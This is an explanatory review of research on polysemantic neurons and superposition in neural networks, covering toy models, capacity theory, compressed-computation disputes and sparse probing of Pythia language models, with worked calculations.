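Superposition assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength. A network could break this rule. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and 3 for cars. It looks polysemantic, and no weighted sum can pick out the cats, because any weight that raises the score for cats raises it even more for cars. A few neurons in the next layer can do it, though. If a is the activation, the expression

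ReLU(a − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(a − 1.5)

is 0.5 at a = 1 and zero at both a = 0 and a = 3. The first neuron then carries two features in one dimension, but not as directions.

Black and colleagues looked for signs that real networks depend on the strength of activations. They scaled up one layer's activations for a photo of a cougar, without changing their direction, and the classifier eventually labelled the photo a cheetah. In a purely linear network, scaling would have left the label unchanged.

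Black and colleagues explain such effects with polytopes, which are regions of activation space with flat boundaries. Each ReLU neuron divides the space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, the neurons divide the space into a huge number of regions, and within each region the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Black and colleagues propose that a feature corresponds to a group of neighbouring regions. A direction that passes through several such groups would then have several meanings.

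Their experiments partly supported this idea. As it predicts, images of different classes had more boundaries between them, relative to their distance, than images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and an untrained network didn't show it. But when the researchers scaled activations up, labels often changed in places with few boundaries, which the idea doesn't predict. They also used a standard method for splitting data into additive parts to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 Small. Most had a single meaning, even though the individual neurons were highly polysemantic.

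That last result supports the idea that features are directions, but not superposition, because 64 directions fit easily into a layer with hundreds of dimensions or more. One would expect the same result from a layer with ordinary features that don't line up with its neurons.

### Calculations that need mixed inputs

Some tasks make mixing useful. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers x and y, although a single layer of neurons can only add up its inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the sum. It can use the identity

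xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with straight segments. For s ≥ 0, the sum ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) + … equals s² at every whole number, and mirror-image neurons do the same for negative values.

One of the neurons therefore computes ReLU(x + y − 2). Someone who changes x and y one at a time would find that it fires when either is large, and would probably call it polysemantic. But the problem has just two dimensions and needs no superposition. One could also object that x + y is the real feature and the neuron represents only that.

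The same objection applies more widely, because a neuron may represent a single property that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines concepts to include those with no natural human description, and notes that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts people readily understand. The neuron for vertical rails was a mild case, since anyone can recognize a rail once someone points it out.

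In language models, a neuron can also appear polysemantic because a single word has several meanings. A neuron that recognizes the spelling "bank" will fire in sentences about rivers and in sentences about loans. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* argues that measures of polysemanticity can wrongly count such a neuron as responding to unrelated things, and that earlier studies hadn't checked whether the inputs shared a word.

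Each of these explanations differs from superposition in something one could test, at least in principle:

| Explanation | Result that would favour it over superposition |
|---|---|
| Features don't line up with neurons | A change of axes gives every feature an axis of its own |
| Accidents at the start of training | Neurons still share features when there are far more neurons than features |
| Codes that use strength | The same direction has different meanings at different strengths |
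| Calculations with mixed inputs | The neuron follows a simple formula, such as x + y, over the whole range of inputs |
| A concept without a name | New inputs with the suspected common property also activate the neuron |

A single network could contain examples of all these explanations. Comparing them was also difficult in practice before 2023, because the first two tests require a list of the layer's features, which nobody had.

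### No list of features

For images, researchers could at least use datasets in which people had outlined and named objects. Mu and Andreas used one with 1,105 concepts, but it covered only what annotators had thought of, which did not include vertical rails. A dataset with more labels would still not show which of those concepts the network represents.

The question was also harder to settle because researchers had no agreed definition of a feature. Under the broad definition in the glossary of *Zoom In*, the cat-and-car neuron counts as a single "polysemantic feature". Under a stricter definition, it responds to three features, or two if cat faces and cat legs count as one. Olah and colleagues wrote that their field had no consensus on what it was studying, which methods to use or how to evaluate results.

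Sampling was another problem, because networks can pack rare features together most easily. If a feature occurs in one input out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Mu and Andreas used a sample of 10,000 in their second experiment, on a network that compares pairs of sentences. They also left out every neuron that was active in fewer than 5% of the pairs. This was sensible, since a handful of examples isn't enough to describe a neuron, but it excluded the neurons that respond only to rare things.

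### Misleading examples

A neuron's strongest inputs can mislead even when the sample is large. If one of the dog neurons that also carry the car signal has an activation of 10 for dogs and 3 for cars, its 25 strongest images will all show dogs, and it will look monosemantic. If the network spreads a feature thinly over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, that feature may not appear among the strongest inputs of any of them.

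More neurons appear to respond to unrelated concepts when their weaker activations are included. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended Mu and Andreas's method to the whole range of a neuron's activations. It found that about 85% of 128 sampled neurons fired for unrelated concepts, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the highest activations. Some of the increase is probably not meaningful. Many of the additional labels were lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", which may describe activations that the network doesn't use for anything specific.

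The opposite mistake is to take a coherent set of top examples as proof that the network uses a direction. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions had coherent top images too. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that top examples can also be misleading in language models, and *Mechanistic?* (2024) cites them among those who observed that a single neuron can activate for several disparate concepts. The same paper adds that concepts in text can combine in nonlinear ways, which makes them harder to isolate.

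### Access, tools and people

Lack of access to activations was probably not the main obstacle. Szegedy and colleagues could examine AlexNet in 2013, and by 2022 Black and colleagues could use both InceptionV1 and GPT-2. These networks were large enough to contain polysemantic neurons and small enough to study in detail.

Tools mattered more. Olah and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, said that software four of them had built made their research possible. Outsiders had to write their own or adapt what others had published. Black and colleagues, for example, chose InceptionV1 because so much earlier work had used it, then found that the widely available version differed from the original network. Tools improved towards the end of 2022, when a free software library gave researchers access to the activations of a set of small language models. A public website was also being built to show the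 inputs that most strongly activated each neuron in those models.

It is harder to say how much a shortage of researchers mattered, because there is no good count of how many people worked on the question. But the work was slow. Olah and colleagues reported spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. Geva and colleagues examined 160 neurons, about a quarter of one per cent of the 65,536 in their model. At one minute each, examining all of them would have taken one person about 27 working weeks.

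Even a correct description of every neuron would not have revealed how many features the layer represents, because a feature can be spread over many neurons, each of which can carry many features. Answering that question required a different method. More people could have described more neurons, but they would have helped mainly by making it more likely that someone found such a method.

### An activation function designed to separate features

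In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing the network. They replaced GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use, with a function called SoLU (softmax linear unit). SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a factor that depends on how large it is compared with the others in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ)/(exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ)).

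Large values stay mostly intact and smaller ones shrink. In a layer of four neurons, a feature that uses only the first neuron, with values (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same length spread evenly over two neurons, (2.8, 2.8, 0, 0), comes out as about (1.3, 1.3, 0, 0) and loses more than half its length. Spreading a feature over several neurons weakens its signal, so training should favour one neuron per feature.

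To judge whether a neuron had a single meaning, the researchers spent about a minute looking at the ten pieces of text that activated it most. More neurons passed this test with SoLU than with GELU.

The network could get around this penalty, however, because SoLU was followed by LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the activations and rescales the result to a standard size. In the example, both vectors have a length of 2 after LayerNorm, so the spread-out feature regains the size it lost. The researchers suspected that superposition might survive because a network could spread a feature over many neurons with very small activations, which LayerNorm would then enlarge. Such a feature wouldn't show up in the ten texts that activate any neuron most strongly.

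The experiment supports the idea that the nonlinear function influences whether features line up with neurons. It doesn't show whether the network represented fewer features in superposition or merely moved them to places the test didn't cover. One could check by searching for neurons with small activations before LayerNorm and a large effect on the predicted word.

### What was still open at the start of 2023

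Around the turn of 2022 to 2023, researchers had a detailed theory of superposition and toy networks that showed it, but they lacked well-studied cases in real models. They didn't even agree that computing features in superposition was worth a network's while, because a nonlinear function applied to overlapping features makes the interference between them worse. The open problems included some basic experiments:

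- Take a polysemantic neuron in a language model with one layer, and find out how the model tells which of the neuron's features is present. With only one layer, the neuron can affect nothing but the prediction, so there are few steps to trace.
- Take one of those features and find every neuron that represents it. If the list is complete, altering just those neurons should leave the model unable to detect the feature.
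- Choose a simple property, such as "this token is a number", train a probe to detect it and see how many neurons the probe needs.
- Train a small language model with 100 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, where four is usual, and see whether superposition disappears.

The last experiment could fail even if the hypothesis is right, because a much larger model might also learn features too rare for a smaller one to learn, and pack those into its neurons as well. Probing was a more manageable first step, and Gurnee and colleagues tried it in 2023.

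## Toy networks whose features are known

Elhage and colleagues addressed the lack of a known list of features by generating synthetic data whose features they chose themselves. They trained networks small enough to read each feature's direction from the weights. Testing for superposition then mostly meant counting the features a network represented and checking whether they outnumbered its dimensions.

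### Squeezing a list through a narrow layer

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a feature is on with probability p = 1 − S. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

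Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space. The network reads out the feature by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ, adding a bias bᵢ and applying the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix for encoding and decoding so that each feature's direction would be unambiguous.

Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts toward this sum. For a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, a floppy-ear feature would have high importance. Sparse features, uneven importance and more features than dimensions are assumptions about real data that the experiment can't test.

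In one of their first experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were always on, the network represented the five most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions until sparsity was high, when they began to share too.

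In a control experiment, the same network without the final ReLU represented only the five most important features, however sparse the data was. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results with their own code, written from a draft of the paper, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them.

### Why the ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

Without the ReLU, the cost of an arrangement is roughly

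Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out or representing them too weakly, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. Suppose two equally important features have to fit into one dimension. The loss is 1 if the network stores one and drops the other, and 2 if it stores both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. Shrinking both values lowers the loss to 1 at best, so a linear network gains nothing by storing both features in the same dimension.

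The ReLU removes negative interference, as it did with the three colours, so two features in opposite directions cause errors only when both are on. If each is on with probability p = 0.01, exactly one is on in about 2% of inputs (2p) and both are on in 0.01% (p²), so the harmless case is about 200 times as common as the harmful one.

### Five features in a plane

Positive interference is harder to remove, and a network with five features in two dimensions can't avoid it. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on features of varying importance. With dense data, it represented two features at right angles. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

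Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. Let every direction have squared length s and every readout have bias b, and switch on one feature at full strength. Its own readout is s + b, which should be 1. The readout of each neighbour is 0.309s + b, which should be 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.691s = 1, so

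s = 1.447 and b = −0.447.

The two remaining features get −0.809 × 1.447 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU also sets to zero. The network therefore outputs 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four, although it represents all five in only two dimensions.

The negative bias removes the false signal, and the longer directions offset what the bias subtracts from the true one. However, a feature with strength v now reads 1.447v − 0.447, so any feature weaker than 0.309 reads zero. A smaller bias lets some interference through but preserves weak features better. The table compares the squared error of several arrangements, summed over the five readouts, when exactly one randomly chosen feature is on with a random strength between 0 and 1. Features that an arrangement drops read zero.

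| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 0.200 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 0.067 |
| Pentagon with s = 1 and b = 0 | 0.064 |
| Pentagon with s = 1.447 and b = −0.447 | 0.032 |
| Pentagon with s = 1.24 and b = −0.24 | 0.018 |

Without a bias, the pentagon is hardly better than dropping a feature, but a moderate bias cuts its error by more than two thirds. This agrees with the trained networks, which combined a slightly negative bias with directions longer than 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that networks in several later experiments of this kind also ended with a small negative bias, about the same for every feature.

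The arrangement fails badly when two features that aren't neighbours are on together. With s = 1.447, b = −0.447 and both features at full strength, each one's output is 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −0.17 before the ReLU, which sets both to zero. The feature between them is off, but it gets a signal from each side and its output is 0.447. The arrangement therefore works only if such pairs are rare.

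### Sudden changes and correlated features

The switch from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Return to two features in one dimension, each either fully on or off, as in the example from the survey by Shi and colleagues, but give the extra feature importance I and the other importance 1. Dropping the extra feature costs I·p, dropping the other costs p, and storing both in opposite directions costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is cheapest when I lies between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p:

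| Chance that a feature is on | Importance at which the extra feature shares |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 to 99 |
| 20% | 0.25 to 4 |
| 50% | no range, only a tie at 1 |

As the importance of the extra feature crosses the lower limit, the length of its best direction jumps from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries much like those the theory predicted. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found that some transitions are gradual. He also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed, which occurs when both features are important and often on. In this arrangement, both features point the same way, so the network doesn't distinguish between them.

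In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry "too elegant to be true" of networks in general and suspected that it partly reflected their simplified setup.

Their results on correlated features are more useful for experiments on real models, where features rarely occur independently. In one network with ten dimensions, they used two groups of ten features, and the features in each group were always on or off together. The network placed features from the same group at nearly right angles to each other and let the two groups interfere. Someone who tested it only on inputs from one group would find ten features in ten dimensions and little or no superposition. Too uniform a set of texts could mislead researchers studying a language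 model in the same way.

When the network lacked room to represent two correlated features a and b separately, it could merge them into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and discard the difference between them. So a direction that researchers find in a real model may be a blend of features that tend to occur together.

### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its limited dimensions among features. They define the capacity of feature i, roughly the fraction of a dimension it gets, as

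Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, so together they add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. Otherwise, the network could improve by moving capacity between those features. A feature gets a whole dimension if, even then, more capacity would help it more than the others. It gets none if even the first little capacity it received would reduce the loss more elsewhere. Features share only when returns diminish, so that each addition of capacity helps a feature less than the previous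 one. With increasing returns, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that computes the sum v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Returns diminish when the kurtosis of the features is above 3. For features with a mean of zero, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², and it is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is on with probability p and then takes a uniformly random value between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes worthwhile once p falls below 0.6.

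Their formulas also show how a feature's importance affects whether it shares dimensions. In a network with three neurons and six features, five of them equally important, the sixth feature shares dimensions at p = 0.01 if its importance is between about 0.02 and 2.5 times that of the others. Below this range the network doesn't represent the feature, and above it the feature has its own dimension. At p = 0.3 the range narrows to between about 0.5 and 1.6.

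This explains why one layer can contain both shared and dedicated dimensions, but it doesn't explain polysemantic neurons in particular. The network's output is a single sum, so the network doesn't need to separate the features' contributions. Rotating the neurons' weights also leaves that sum unchanged, so the model has no privileged basis. When Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues, some nonlinear functions produced more polysemanticity than others, so it is risky to apply a toy model's exact thresholds to a real model.

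### Absolute values with too few neurons

The networks that rebuild their input only store features. To see whether a network can also compute in superposition, Elhage and colleagues let the features take values between −1 and 1 and trained a network to output the absolute value of each. This time the hidden layer consisted of ReLU neurons and the network had separate matrices for input and output:

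h = ReLU(W₁x) and y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network learned this solution when it had three features and six neurons. Elhage and colleagues then gave it 100 features, each 20% less important than the one before, and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly.

When each feature was on in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic. At these intermediate frequencies, important features had dedicated neurons, while many less important features shared neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

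Some of the shared neurons followed a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), and the network adds half its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. If x₂ = −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to output 2 and a false 0.25 to output 1. If x₁ = 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to output 1 but a false 4 to output 2. Another neuron responds to x₁ and pushes output 2 below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. Output 1 therefore receives little interference, and the network cancels most of the interference in output 2.

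It is harder to tell how much extra computation the network gains by sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can't compare the losses of networks trained at different sparsities, because changing the sparsity changes the task. A fairer test would keep the sparsity fixed and compare the trained network with one that computes 20 absolute values exactly and outputs a constant for the other 80, but they didn't report this. Training presumably favours shared neurons because they lower the loss, but we don't know by how much.

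### A network that only seemed to compute in superposition

A comparison of this kind exposed a problem in a later toy model. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of them exactly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represented each feature as a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried the input past the neurons to the output. Such directions are nearly perpendicular but typically overlap by about 0.03, so each feature leaked slightly into the outputs for the other 99.

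Correcting for this leakage effectively changed the neurons' task from computing ReLU(x) to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features. The network's advantage grew as Bhagat and colleagues increased the size of M, and it vanished when they removed M. The neurons' directions lay mainly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues, as one would expect if the neurons were fitting the mixture. A hand-made solution based only on M reproduced the general pattern of the losses but didn't match the trained network exactly.

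The limit on linear readouts explains why M makes such a difference. This network has no ReLU after its output weights, so each output is a weighted sum of 50 activations. Whatever the neurons compute, 50 activations can explain on average at most half the variance of 100 uncorrelated targets of equal variance. A network that computes half the targets exactly and outputs the average value for the others reaches this limit, so no network of this form can have a lower squared error. Mixing the features makes the targets correlated, and then 50 well-chosen directions can explain more than half the variance without superposition.

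In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the conjunction of every pair of sparse inputs. Newgas remarked that few people had investigated whether networks can learn the circuits that theorists had designed for this task.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* rescued the 100-feature task by removing the residual connection and penalizing the fourth power of the error. It found that the resulting network's neurons work like a code, in which each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To check this, the researchers took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another feature whose set was the same size. The second feature's output was the strongest every time.

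They also rebuilt the network by hand. They kept only the list of which neurons each feature uses, and replaced all the weights with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's, while the best network without superposition had a loss 26 times as high. This is stronger evidence than a plot of polysemantic neurons, because the researchers can explain how the network computes its answer and build another that does nearly as well.

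The result depends on the choice of loss, however. The limit on squared error still holds, so this network can't have a lower average squared error than one that handles half the features exactly and outputs the average for the others. It makes many small errors instead of a few large ones, which reduces the loss only if the loss penalizes large errors more heavily than squared error does. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried was high enough. Nobody trains a language model to minimize either kind of error on a list of features, so it isn't clear which of these networks a layer in a language model resembles more.

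The paper also says that until very recently there were no toy models in which training produced computation in superposition. This is hard to reconcile with the absolute-value network of 2022. One difference is that the older network has a bias and a ReLU after its output weights, which can remove interference as they do in the pentagon. The limit on linear readouts doesn't apply to it, so it could benefit from sharing neurons even under squared error. The comparison at a fixed sparsity would show whether it does.

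*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which is not part of the dispute, reports without objection the conclusions that the network of Braun and colleagues mostly exploited the mixing and that the network trained on the fourth power computes in superposition.

### Agreement with what researchers already knew

To argue that their toy networks were relevant to real ones, Elhage and colleagues listed four observations that the toy networks matched:

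- Many kinds of real network contain polysemantic neurons.
- The same layer often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning.
- In InceptionV1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons. Later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears where early layers detect edges, and specific things are rarer.
- In transformer language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. That layer may have to distinguish meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each of these would be a sparse feature.

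They also noticed that many neurons in the absolute-value network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic when it is most active and polysemantic at lower activations, a pattern researchers had seen in language models.

These matches are weak confirmation, because researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons before anyone built the toy networks, and superposition was an attempt to explain them, so it had to fit them. Other explanations fit them too, including features that don't line up with neurons and accidents at the start of training. If superposition made polysemantic neurons certain and a rival explanation gave them a 90% chance, finding such neurons would shift the odds toward superposition by a factor of only about 1.1.

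The theory also allows polysemantic neurons to be concentrated in different layers in different models. In InceptionV1 they are more common in late layers, while in language models they are especially common in the first. Sparsity can explain both patterns, but only if the relevant features are rarer in those layers. Elhage and colleagues gave plausible reasons to expect this but did not measure it. Their open questions included how to estimate the sparsity and importance of features in real models and how to test statistically for superposition.

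A better test would check a prediction of the toy networks that nobody had used in designing them. Elhage and colleagues reported, for example, that toy networks with more superposition were easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input, though they knew of other good explanations for the same weakness in real networks. The pentagon suggests a more specific test, because it implies that neurons in an MLP layer should combine large input weights with negative biases if they have to pick features out of a crowded residual stream. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this combination in Pythia, a family of language models.

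## Early layers: word pairs spread over several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the first few MLP layers of language models, where they thought it was most likely. Tokenizers split many expressions that belong together. "Social security" becomes two tokens, and "Harvard" becomes "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it. It is therefore useful for early layers to detect particular sequences of tokens, and the useful sequences probably far outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found small groups of neurons that jointly detect such sequences, which they believed was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model.

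### Probes restricted to a few neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons in a layer, whereas an ordinary probe can use all of them. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron tracks the feature, but if the probe needs three neurons, the feature may be spread over several. A common worry about probes is that they compute the feature themselves from information scattered across the layer, and restricting the number of neurons makes this harder.

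Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters, has 8,192 neurons, which allows about 92 billion groups of three. The quickest method scores each neuron separately by subtracting its average activation on inputs without the feature from its average on inputs with it, then keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. The slowest method searches for the best group and can prove that no other group is better, although Gurnee and colleagues limited the search to 50 promising neurons and one minute.

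They judged the probes by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). A perfect probe scores 1. These are the averages over all models and features, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 |
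| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Search for the best group | 0.831 | 0.902 |

The quick method does almost as well as the slow one. Random neurons also do surprisingly well, so a score of 0.75 says little about whether the chosen neurons have anything special to do with a feature. (Gurnee and colleagues usually narrowed each layer to its 1,024 most promising neurons first, so the random ones may not have been entirely random.)

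The study covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. It tested more than 100 yes-or-no features, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text.

### Twenty-one word pairs

For their superposition experiment, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common word pairs in a large collection of text. They dropped pairs in which one word makes the other easy to guess, then hand-picked 21 whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words. These include "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room".

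For each word pair, the researchers aimed to collect 2,000 snippets of text that end with the pair, 4,000 that end with the first word followed by a different one, and 4,000 that end with the second word preceded by a different one. The probe for "social security" therefore had to distinguish it from phrases like "social media" and "national security". Without these contrasts, a neuron that responds only to the token "security" would have scored well. The first layer of a Pythia model can't do this task because its neurons receive information only about the current token. The second layer, numbered 1, is the first that can detect a pair.

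Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably from "International Covenant". On 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have taken the neuron for a detector of German word fragments.

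Later layers can detect "social security" from three neurons of this kind together, but not from any one alone. In one layer, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond more strongly to "social security" than to most phrases containing only one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to other sequences, some even more strongly, but these sequences differ between neurons. The sum of the three activations was therefore higher for "social security" than for almost any other combination of tokens they observed. They show similar examples for all 21 pairs in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

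### Why word pairs can share neurons

A later layer can detect word pairs by adding up two polysemantic neurons, as the imaginary car neuron of Black and colleagues did to detect car wheels. Suppose neuron A detects both "social security" and "prime factors". It receives 1 if the previous word is "social" or "prime" and another 1 if the current word is "security" or "factors", then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Neuron B does the same for "social security" and "blood pressure".

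| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| social factors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| national security | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A's activation alone can't distinguish "social security" from "prime factors", or from "social factors", a pair it isn't meant to detect. The sum of the two neurons' activations can, because only "social security" activates both.

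The same method works on a large scale. Suppose each word pair activates three of a layer's 8,192 neurons, and no two word pairs share more than one neuron. Adding up the activations of one word pair's three neurons then gives 3 when that pair appears, and at most 1 when a different pair does. Each word pair uses three of the 33.5 million possible two-neuron combinations, and no other word pair can use the same ones, so the layer could represent at most about 11 million word pairs. A real layer would represent far fewer, because this count ignores accidental triggers such as "social factors".

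The scheme depends on only one word pair ending at any given token, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs. If several pairs could be present at once, three wrong ones could each activate one of the three neurons and produce a false 3. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference by whether the features are on at the same time. Word pairs cause only alternating interference, in which one feature is on and the network must avoid mistaking it for another. A threshold can usually handle this. In simultaneous interference, both features are on and the network must recognize each of them, which is much harder.

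Word pairs are also either present or absent. Whether a text is in French depends on many weak clues, so the signal may vary in strength, and a small true value is easy to confuse with interference. For features like this, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to have a single meaning, mostly in the middle layers.

The probes' scores for word pairs depended on k in much the same way at every model size, which fits the theory less neatly. A layer of the largest model has eight times as many neurons as a layer of the smallest, so one might expect it to use fewer neurons per word pair. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn more rare features, which would keep neurons scarce. That is plausible, but it means either result would have been consistent with the theory.

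### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the large input weights and negative biases that the pentagon suggests. In an appendix, they extend that arrangement to n features, with exactly one on at a time.

They space the n directions evenly around a circle of radius α and give each feature one neuron to detect it. Neuron j has the input weights wⱼ and the bias b. When feature i is on, the neuron's value before the ReLU is

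wⱼ · wᵢ + b = α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b.

This should be 1 when i = j and no more than 0 otherwise. The hardest case is a neighbouring feature, at an angle of 2π/n, so the conditions are α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives

α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −cos(2π/n)/(1 − cos(2π/n)).

Gurnee and colleagues use the product of the bias and the length of the input weights, b·α, as a signature of superposition:

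| Features in the plane | Length α | Bias b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.4 | −88 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

(The formula that the appendix gives for the product is really the formula for b alone. Both fall as n grows, so the argument survives the slip.)

The reason for these values is easiest to see with ten features. If the directions had length 1, the correct neuron would get 1 and its neighbours would get 0.81. Longer weights widen this gap, and the negative bias subtracts the amount all three share. As in the pentagon, two features that are active together can produce a false signal in the neuron between them.

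Gurnee and colleagues calculated the product for every neuron in all seven models and found a striking difference in the early layers, in the direction they had predicted. They took this as a sign that the first 25% of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. They wrote in the paper that the weights "suggest" this, but used the stronger wording "we conclude" in a post presenting the paper.

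The more cautious wording is better because the construction has one neuron for each feature, and the features are crowded in the plane that the neurons read from. In a transformer, that plane corresponds to the residual stream. The signature therefore indicates bottleneck superposition, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They count it as suggestive evidence of neuron superposition because they expect the same method of suppressing interference to work with fewer neurons than features, and because they think the two kinds of superposition may occur together.

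A neuron could also have these weights because it responds to something rare and specific. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author, provides evidence for this. It compared five copies of GPT-2 that started training from different random weights, looking for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every copy. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the paper's threshold, and most of those had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or to medical text.

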